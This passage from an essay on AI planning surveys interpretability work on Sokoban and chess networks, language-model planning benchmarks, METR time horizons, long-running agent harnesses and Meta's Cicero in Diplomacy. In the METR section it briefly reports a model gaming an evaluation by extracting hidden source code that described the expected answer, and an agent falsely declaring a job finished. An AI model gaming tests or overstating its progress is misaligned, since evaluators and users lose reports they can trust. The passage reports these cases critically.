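Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that reproduced a planner's choices almost perfectly by some other means. The definition used here does exclude such a network, and good moves alone can't show whether a network compares predicted results.

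Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a network of the same design. They required evidence that it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. First they trained probes on the network's internal activity to predict, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Together, their predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate when the network had extra time before moving. In some levels, the network first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

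To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without interference, the network took the short route. The researchers then altered its internal activity, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. They tested 200 levels in which the player had to walk somewhere and 200 in which it had to push a box, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs of each kind. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network then solved by the long route.

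| Layer altered | Walking: plan pattern | Walking: random pattern | Pushing: plan pattern | Pushing: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results for the random patterns varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 points for walking, but that variation can't explain most of the differences. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone can give, because the researchers wrote a different plan into the network and this caused the network to follow it.

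In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. Some groups of its units store the direction in which a box will leave each square. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another path take over. The connections that extend a path also encode how each push changes a box's position, so the network had learned part of a world model without being given one. Wiping the long-term contents of 59 of these direction-storing groups cut the network's success rate by 57.6%, while wiping 37 other groups cut it by 10.5%. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers strengthened the path-extending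 connections by 40%.

### Looking ahead in chess

Chess networks are much larger and harder to interpret. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built like AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues removed Leela's search and studied the network alone, which still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, because simple rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough to solve them.

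In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn captures it, and White then mates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight move. The researchers tested this by replacing what the network had stored for one square with what it stored for the same square in a slightly different position. Doing this to the square of the player's second move lowered the odds of the correct first move by an average equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. For the most sensitive of the unrelated squares, the average effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. A probe also identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy before the network had made the first.

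This is good evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles with a single best line and don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They show that the network represents that line, but not that it compares the line with others, so the evidence for planning in the full sense is weaker here than in Sokoban. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) have since traced more of Leela's tactical considerations and report that it reasons in parallel, which may be closer to comparing lines.

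Leela can also find the right plan and not follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the network's top move at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but 87.3% of them involved a sacrifice, and the last layers tend to favour safe moves. That tendency serves well in ordinary games, but when the researchers weakened it, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. With enough search, the complete Leela program recovers such moves, which is one practical reason to compare futures explicitly and not rely on the network's first answer.

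Networks can show foresight even when nobody designed them to play games. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) trained an image-editing model on up to three million pictures of chess puzzles with the best move marked. On new puzzles, the model marked the right move 56% of the time in a single attempt, while copying the move from the most similar training position worked 18.6% of the time. When the researchers changed one piece so that a different move became best, the model found the new move 39.5% of the time, against 6.7% for copying. The model therefore does more than recall positions, but these scores don't show how it chooses moves.

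A written plan is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained language models on a three-by-three board game. One model wrote that its opponent would have to block on a certain square and that it could therefore force a win, and its move was the best available. But the same text misdescribed the pieces on the board, so the reasoning in it could hardly have produced the move.

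### What imagining takes

When MuZero searches, it represents positions that are not on the board, which is imagination in the functional sense. People who hold embodied theories of imagination will say that human imagining is different. On their view, imagining a cup means partly reactivating the brain's systems for seeing a cup and reaching for it, so a program that never had such systems cannot imagine anything.

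Direct evidence for the part about seeing comes from a team led by Varun Wadia, which recorded single neurons in 16 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients looked at hundreds of pictures, then closed their eyes and imagined some of the objects. According to *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects*, about 80% of the visually responsive neurons in a region that recognises objects used a common code to represent them. Wadia told NPR, in Michigan Public's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026), that about 40% of the neurons that had responded to an object became active again, about as strongly, when the patient imagined it.

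The evidence about movement is weaker. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* found that visual imagery activated an area involved in preparing movements, along with areas for language and memory. Activity in one movement area doesn't show that imagining depends on it.

Both findings concern how human brains imagine. A brain that evolved to see and move could be expected to reuse those systems for imagining, but this doesn't show that imagining requires them. *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) points out that Wadia's team described the neurons' activity using features taken from an artificial neural network. The format the brain uses for both seeing and imagining therefore has at least a rough counterpart in software.

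People with aphantasia, who report few or no voluntary mental images, provide a test of whether humans need such images to plan. *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* puts the most extreme form at 0.7% of the population. *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia* describes visual imagery as apparently "an important precursor to our ability to plan effectively". If that were true of everyone, people without visual imagery should plan badly.

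People with aphantasia, who have little or no visual imagery, don't seem to be much worse at planning. *Only minimal differences between individuals with congenital aphantasia* (Pounder, Jacob and colleagues) compared 20 people with lifelong aphantasia with 20 others of similar age and IQ. In one test, participants worked out in their heads how many moves it would take to rearrange some balls. As the number of moves grew, the groups differed in how long they took but not in accuracy. A study of 40 people could miss a small difference in accuracy, but other test batteries have given similar results. Pounder (2024) reviews them and says that the differences are sometimes minimal and may appear only in speed or at the hardest levels.

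*A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* reports that people with aphantasia describe imagined futures in less detail, and *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia* finds that they have weaker memory for events in their own lives. But the second paper also notes that they seem to have no difficulty retrieving spatial information. Knowing where things are and what would happen if they moved may be more useful to a planner than a mental picture of them.

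People with aphantasia are evidence that planning doesn't need mental pictures, but not that it can happen without systems for perceiving and moving. They have bodies and, in most cases, a lifetime of seeing, and they may use the brain's visual system without experiencing an image. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* found that people with weak imagery hold visual information in that region just as people with strong imagery do. MuZero is better evidence that planning doesn't need a body's systems for perceiving and moving, because it has no eyes or limbs whose activity it could reuse when it predicts a game of Go.

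### Practising in an imagined world

Engineers also use "imagination" for a technique in which a program practises inside its own world model. The best-known example is Dreamer, which *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) tested on the video game Minecraft. Each game takes place in a new, randomly generated world, and an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Dreamer learned to predict the results of its actions and improved its behaviour by practising in imaginary sequences generated from those predictions. It was the first program to collect diamonds from scratch without learning from human play.

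Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It built a world model from recordings and practised inside that model. It did considerably better than an earlier OpenAI program that also learned from recordings, while using a hundredth of the data. It also beat versions that only copied the recorded actions, so the imagined practice improved on imitation alone.

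MuZero compares possible futures each time it has to move, whereas Dreamer imagines them during training and later acts on what it learned. By the definitions used here, Dreamer imagines, but it isn't necessarily planning when it acts.

In principle, it makes no difference whether a program's predictions are pictures. MuZero reached superhuman play using hidden states that are not pictures. Razlighi's chess model was built to make pictures, and a video version of it draws the board it expects after each move. Razlighi and colleagues found that, with the same amount of training, predicting several moves together improved the model's choice of the first one.

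### Fixed rules and clear goals

The main objection is that games are unlike life. Their rules never change, winning is always clearly defined, and in chess and Go the program has all the relevant information. Jaeger would place them all in a small world, where someone has already defined the problem.

MuZero and Dreamer answer part of the objection, since they learned the rules without being told them. But they could do this only because the rules stayed the same through an enormous amount of experience. MuZero's main Atari results used 20 billion frames of play. A network can lose a million games without consequence, while a bad offer to a landlord may end the negotiation. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites a use of MuZero outside games, to control the data rate in video compression, but that problem can also be repeated endlessly and has a result that a computer can measure.

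Board games differ from the baker's negotiation in other ways that matter as much. MuZero's designers say that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker, and the baker's program doesn't know what the rival applicant has offered. AlphaZero predicts its opponent by playing the other side itself, which works because both players want to win and only one can. A landlord may want a reliable tenant as much as the baker wants a shop, so a negotiating program needs a model of what the particular people involved want and believe. A chess game also ends within hours and is rarely interrupted by outside events, so these programs provide little evidence about plans that must survive weeks of interruptions. Guez and colleagues left open whether the kind of planning they found would work in environments as complex as the real world.

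Games also avoid the problem of grounding. The rules of chess define a knight completely, so a program can know everything about it without senses. Skill at chess therefore doesn't show that a program could understand something physical, such as the damp in the baker's cellar.

These objections count against generalising from games, but they don't show that the programs fail to plan. The claim that planning needs a body covers every planner, so one clear exception refutes it. MuZero chooses actions by comparing the predicted results of different sequences, and the Sokoban network changes its route when someone changes its plan. This meets every part of the definition of planning, so it would be odd to call it an imitation. A critic can ask for more, such as goals of the program's own or an understanding of what winning means, but the body would then be needed for those things rather than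 for planning.

The programs are weaker evidence that software without a body could handle the lease. AlphaZero and MuZero became good planners by practising the same task many times. The baker's program will negotiate with this landlord only once, so most of its information about him and landlords like him must come from something other than practice.

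## Language models on planning tests and long tasks

The baker's program cannot practise on its landlord, but the language model inside it was trained on a lot of text about landlords. That training might let it plan in situations it has never met, or it might let it repeat plans that other people wrote, and the two can look the same to an observer. For several years researchers argued over which of these language models were doing, and much of the argument was about planning problems with toy blocks.

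### Blocksworld

In Blocksworld, a planner has to rearrange blocks into a given set of stacks, moving one block at a time and only blocks with nothing on top of them. Suppose C sits on A, B stands alone beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The plan that works is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B. Although the finished tower needs B on C, making that move first would leave A buried under two blocks. Moving C to the table and then putting A on B wouldn't work either, because B can't move onto C while A is on top of it.

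A computer can check any answer to such a problem, but a correct answer may come from memory, since this problem appears in AI textbooks. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University therefore also used a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld. Picking up a block becomes "attack", lifting one block off another becomes "feast", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. The rules are the same, so a conventional planning program does equally well on both versions, but a model that relies on text about blocks from its training should do much worse on the disguised one.

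*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, solved 34% of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and about 4% of the disguised ones. Of 50 people who tried ordinary Blocksworld, 78% produced a valid plan.

### Kambhampati's case for an external checker

Kambhampati concluded that language models don't plan. In his view they retrieve something that resembles the plans in their training text and adapt it to the question. One of his arguments was that the models of that time did the same amount of computing for each word, however hard the problem was, while a program that searches for a plan takes longer on harder problems.

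He still thought the models were useful. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), which he wrote with Valmeekam and others, proposes that the model suggest a plan and a separate program check it against the rules. If the checker finds a fault, it reports the fault and the model tries again. A correct checker never accepts an invalid plan. With up to 15 rounds, GPT-4's score on ordinary Blocksworld rose to 82%. On the disguised version it reached only about 10%, because the checker can't supply a good plan when the model fails to produce one.

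Kambhampati wanted the checker outside the model because models were bad at checking their own work. When his group asked GPT-4 to check its own Blocksworld plans in 2023, it approved most of the faulty ones. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) cites later studies by Stechly and colleagues in which language models again struggled to correct themselves on planning tasks. But in 2025 a Google DeepMind team using newer models reported large gains on Blocksworld from self-criticism alone.

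An external checker also needs complete rules. The baker could build one for parts of the lease, such as the £3,000 ceiling or the order in which the council needs the forms, but nobody could build one that predicts with certainty how the landlord will respond to an offer.

### From o1 to the planning competition

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. This weakened the argument about effort, because such a model can write more when a problem is harder. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), by Kambhampati's group, reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones.

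The group's *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) stresses how fragile this performance was. On the disguised problems, o1-preview scored 41.6% when the prompt included a worked example and 37.3% when random strings replaced the misleading words. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took over a minute. On longer problems, with six to 20 blocks, o1-preview solved only about 24%. Given problems with no solution, it identified them as unsolvable about a quarter of the time and often produced a plan anyway. Memorized blocks problems could no longer explain the results, but Kambhampati still had good reason to want a checker for the model's plans.

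The tests then got much harder, and the models improved faster. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Sokoban, lifts and delivery trucks. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. Each model received the rules and the problem in a formal planning language, without any tools, and a separate program checked its plan. The researchers then replaced every meaningful name with a random string and tried again. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, had GPT-5 level with LAMA, a widely used conventional planner. A 2026 revision added newer models and stronger planners:

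| | Solved with normal names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best conventional planner on the normal problems and nearly matched it on the disguised ones. Its written reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure, remarking for instance that one puzzle was Sokoban. Recognition, which could have let it rely on memory, can't have kept its score up, because it lost seven problems in those four domains and seven in the other four.

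The second column matters more than the first for the question of bodies, because random strings remove most of the help a model might get from the knowledge of people who have driven trucks and lifted boxes. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 6% of its successes when random strings replaced words like "truck" and "load".

The totals make the comparison with conventional planners look more one-sided than it is. Gemini did best on problems whose plans repeat a pattern, but it solved only 16 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The planners ran on a single processor core with a 30-minute limit and usually finished in seconds, whereas the models needed large clusters of chips. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, but conventional planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest one.

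The claim that language models can't plan is out of date, but Kambhampati is still right that their plans need outside checking. Corrêa and colleagues used a checker to tell valid plans from invalid ones, and Gemini failed on 115 problems. Without the checker, a user would not know which plans to trust.

### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025 a team at Apple led by Parshin Shojaee published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which argued that reasoning models fail once puzzles become complex enough. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A puzzle with *n* discs takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 moves and ten need 1,023. The models did well on small puzzles but solved almost none beyond a certain size. Near that size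 they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle didn't help much.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, naming Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. The reply began partly as a joke and contained mathematical mistakes, but it raised two serious objections. First, the Apple team had asked models to write out every move, and the full list for the largest puzzles exceeded the models' output limits. Some answers included a note that the list was being cut short. Second, the team had included river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a three-person boat, which have no solution, and had counted the models' answers as failures. The models did well when Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would solve a 15-disc tower.

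The point about the river crossing settles the matter for those puzzles, but output limits explain only some of the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. If a move takes about ten tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), 15 discs would need more than 300,000 tokens, far above the limit of 64,000 in Apple's tests. Ten discs would need only about 10,000, yet several models failed at that size. A Spanish team led by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela reran both puzzles later in 2025. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. On the Tower of Hanoi they still had trouble at around eight discs, even when the researchers let them work in stages.

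Occasional mistakes on individual moves could account for much of that. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete a seven-disc tower in about 28% of attempts, an eight-disc tower in about 8%, and a ten-disc tower almost never. Its score would appear to collapse even though its accuracy on each move had not changed. Such mistakes can't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also reports an abrupt switch from success to failure, but in its tests the amount of reasoning kept growing steadily, and it does not establish whether other leading models behave the same way.

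Later in 2025 a team at Cognizant AI Lab solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. Their system, MAKER, had several fresh copies of a language model vote on each move. The system already had the strategy for the puzzle, so the result tested execution more than planning, but it does show that the length of a task is not in itself a barrier.

### Choosing the rhyme first

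All these tests measure a model's output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey, instead examines the internal workings of one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave it a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and asked for a second line that rhymed. Because the model produces one word at a time, it could have written most of the line without a rhyme in mind and chosen one only at the end.

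Before the model wrote the first word of the new line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It then wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit" beforehand, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted the pattern for "green", it wrote a line about a garden that led sensibly to "green" but didn't rhyme. Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

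The rhyming experiment provides the same kind of causal evidence that Bush and colleagues found in their Sokoban network, where rewriting the plan changed the route. This evidence is harder to dismiss than a good test score, because the words in the middle of the line changed to suit the new ending. But a rhyme is a very short plan, and the experiment doesn't show that the model predicted and compared complete versions of the line. It does refute the common argument that a system that produces one word at a time can't look further ahead.

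### How METR measures a time horizon

A Sokoban plan can run to several hundred moves, but it fails only if the planner makes a mistake. In ordinary work, an agent can find out halfway through that a file is missing or that it misunderstood an instruction. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observes that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. METR proposes measuring this with the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.

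To find an agent's 50% time horizon, METR pays professionals to do a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The agent then tries each task several times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the 50% horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, if an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, and doubling a task's length halves the agent's odds of success, then its chance of success is 67% on a one-hour task (odds of two to one) and 80% on a half-hour task (four to one). Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour.

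METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and that agents usually finish much faster. It also doesn't mean that an agent can do everything a person could do in two hours. The people in METR's tests were new to each task, and an employee who knew the project would often be quicker. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because the answer to one doesn't affect the next.

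### The figures to late 2026

The last estimate, for Claude Opus 4.6, appears in Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The others come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
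| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or about every four months counting from 2023. The last interval is so wide because the best models were finishing nearly all of METR's tasks by early 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's results from a new set that included much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

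The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In the earlier task set, METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Most human times in the new set are also estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that treating these times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error could make each horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%.

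Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not mean the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to half an hour was therefore much easier than raising it from half an hour to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

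Cheating complicates the scores further. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model exploited faults in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. This may have taken some planning, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done the assigned task.

### How errors build up

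Suppose a task takes 100 steps, one mistake ruins it, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. Its chance of finishing is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. At 200 steps, the chance falls to 13%. An agent that rarely makes a mistake in ten minutes of work can therefore fail most tasks that take a day.

Now suppose that the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten. Only one step in 1,000 then does lasting damage, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90%. The agent could take on roughly ten times as many steps as one that repairs nothing, with the same chance of success. Small gains in the reliability of each step can therefore let an agent finish much longer tasks, which is one reason horizons can grow so quickly. Kambhampati's checker also has a wider use here, because a program that finds most errors in time to fix them may help an agent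 more than a better first attempt would.

In practice, errors cluster on particular tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failure came only from random slips, mixed results would be much more common. On many tasks the agent evidently lacked some ability that retrying or checking more often would not have supplied.

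Errors can also cause more errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a long, simple calculation and a plan for it, so the models only had to carry out the plan. The models made more mistakes when the record of their earlier steps contained mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

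### Memory files and task lists

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the text of a long task exceeds that limit, the surrounding software has to cut or summarise the earlier part, or start a new session that contains nothing from the last one. A memory file stores what later sessions will need, and a task list records what remains to be done.

*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* (2025) describes two problems Anthropic's engineers found when they asked an agent to build a large web application. The agent tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. At other times, in a later session, it saw that much of the application already worked and declared the job finished. To address this, the engineers had the agent begin by listing more than 200 features, all marked as failing. In each later session, it read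 the progress notes, tested that the application still ran, worked on one feature, tested it, and saved the code with a note for the next session.

The list made the agent less likely to stop early, and the tests caught errors before other work depended on them. The saved copies of the code let a session undo a bad change. The baker's program could keep similar notes, recording that the survey is due on Thursday and that no offer should go out before then. But a note can be wrong. If one session writes that the council has approved the flue when it has only acknowledged the application, every later session may plan around an approval that doesn't exist. An agent that runs a business for months also has to decide which of thousands of small facts to write down, and it forgets the rest.

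### Hours of software work and months among people

The baker's program catches fewer of its mistakes than the software agent does, catches them later and can repair fewer of them. The software agent can run its code, see within seconds whether it works, and restore yesterday's version if it doesn't. The baker's program may wait a week to learn that an email annoyed the landlord, and it can't take the email back.

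Models also do worse on work that can't be conclusively checked with a test. For one task in METR's November report, models designed new evaluations for METR's staff to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at this kind of work. Faisal notes that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

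Figures from inside companies show similar results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform on work that the company's researchers give them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They managed 79% of the checks on training runs, but failed about three-quarters of the complex coding tasks related to running finished models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

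In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues from such data that forecasters have badly misread METR's chart. He compares the lengths of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and calculates that the lengths extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times longer than those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. The exact ratios are doubtful because they rest on a conversion from another index of ability, and Naam himself discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But the conversion alone cannot explain so large a gap. Agents succeed on about half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, which is far short of succeeding on half of all week-long ones.

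Even a perfect measure of this kind would leave out part of what makes the lease hard. Reading the rules, writing the emails and comparing the offers might take a person ten hours, so METR would class the work as a ten-hour task. But those hours are spread over several months, and a self-contained test doesn't show whether the program could keep pursuing its plan through events such as the sale of the building.

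METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and prioritise the wrong information. Models have since become able to handle longer tasks, and such failures are probably now less common in software work. But this progress is little evidence of how well a model would deal with the landlord, who may have plans of his own and may answer the same email differently in March and in June.

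## The board game Diplomacy: strategy carried out through conversation

AlphaZero predicts a chess opponent by playing the other side itself, but the baker's program can't predict the landlord that way. The landlord may be talking to the rival applicant the same day, and his next move depends partly on what the program tells him. The board game Diplomacy has the same complications, but its rules are fixed, and researchers can compare every promise with what the player did next.

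### Promises that bind nobody

Seven players each lead a European power just before the First World War. A player wins by controlling a majority of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, who may say whatever they like. Then everyone secretly writes an order for each of their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once.

All units are equally strong, so an army can't push another out of a territory without support from a second unit, which may belong to a different player. Suppose England promises that its fleet in Norway will support a German move into Sweden. Germany probably gets Sweden if England keeps its word, but if England uses the fleet for something else, Germany has wasted a turn and may have left a coast undefended. Germany can't check the promise until it is too late to change its own orders. The rules set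 no penalty for breaking the promise, so England risks only losing the other players' trust.

The powers start out roughly equal, so a player needs allies to get ahead. Alliances tend to end in betrayal because only one player can win outright. A good player has to predict who will keep a promise and influence what the others do. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in online games between people, using a language model to label eight tactics in the players' messages, including discussing moves, giving reasons and building rapport. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more supply centres that year, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). Eventual winners also used them more than losers with the same number of centres. But the tactics may not have caused the wins, since a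 player with good prospects may simply attract more conversation.

Online players act only through words and orders, so the game requires no body. Orders can also work as messages, as in Gunboat Diplomacy, a version where players can't talk and have to infer one another's intentions from moves. Meta's program Diplodocus played an opening as Germany that depended heavily on one alliance. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Markus Zijlstra, who also worked on Meta's later program Cicero, still won't play the full opening himself because it feels "uncomfortably committal".

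### How Cicero chooses a move and a message

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a Meta program that plays the full game in English. Cicero could not be trained only by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero was. With enough practice, that method can make a program unbeatable in a two-player game that one side must lose, but in a game with allies the program may instead learn habits that work with copies of itself and make no sense to people. Meta had already seen this happen in a version of Diplomacy without messages.

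Cicero begins by predicting what the other players will do. A model trained to imitate people gives a probability for each possible action, based on the board and the conversation so far. Imitation alone is unreliable, because the model can pick up accidental links between phrases and moves. Cicero therefore adjusts each probability according to how much the action would benefit the player:

adjusted probability of *a* ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

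- τ(a) is the probability that the imitation model gives to action *a*.
- Q(a) is the value of *a* to that player, given what the others are likely to do.
- λ sets how closely the prediction stays to human habits.

Suppose England has promised to withdraw a fleet. The imitation model gives an 80% chance that England will withdraw and a 20% chance that it will attack, but attacking is worth slightly more to England, 0.5 against 0.4. If λ is 1, the predicted chance of withdrawal is still 78%. If λ is 0.1, it falls to 60%, and if λ is 0.02, to 3%. With a high λ, the program therefore predicts that England will play like a typical human, and with a low λ, that it will choose the move worth most to it. England's best move also depends on what Cicero is likely to do, so the program repeats the calculation for both players and averages the results.

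Cicero then samples 1,000 combinations of orders that the other players might give and chooses the action that does best against them, with a small bonus for actions that fit what it has said. It plans only the current turn and uses a trained estimate of how good the resulting position is, whereas AlphaZero searches a tree of future moves.

The chosen action becomes part of an *intent*, which consists of the orders Cicero plans to give and the orders it seeks from the recipient. For the recipient, Cicero picks the action that helps Cicero most among those the recipient is likely to take or would benefit from. A language model then turns the intent into a message. Bakhtin and colleagues trained this model on nearly 13 million messages from human games, which they had labelled with the actions the messages implied. Experts rated messages in 126 situations and found 93% of Cicero's consistent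 with its plan, compared with 76% of those from a language model given neither the plan nor the board.

Finally, Cicero filters the messages. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and another check removes messages that don't fit the intent. A third filter predicts how each message would change the other players' behaviour and discards those that would leave Cicero worse off, such as one that warned a neighbour of an attack. Cicero repeats its planning whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the moves it chose most recently.

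Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will leave the Channel, and withdraws its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and strikes first, at Edinburgh. If England agrees only if France also pulls back two armies, Cicero withdraws the fleet but not the armies, because moving them would leave it exposed. This is strategic action as defined here, because Cicero changes its move when it predicts a different response.

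### The 40 games

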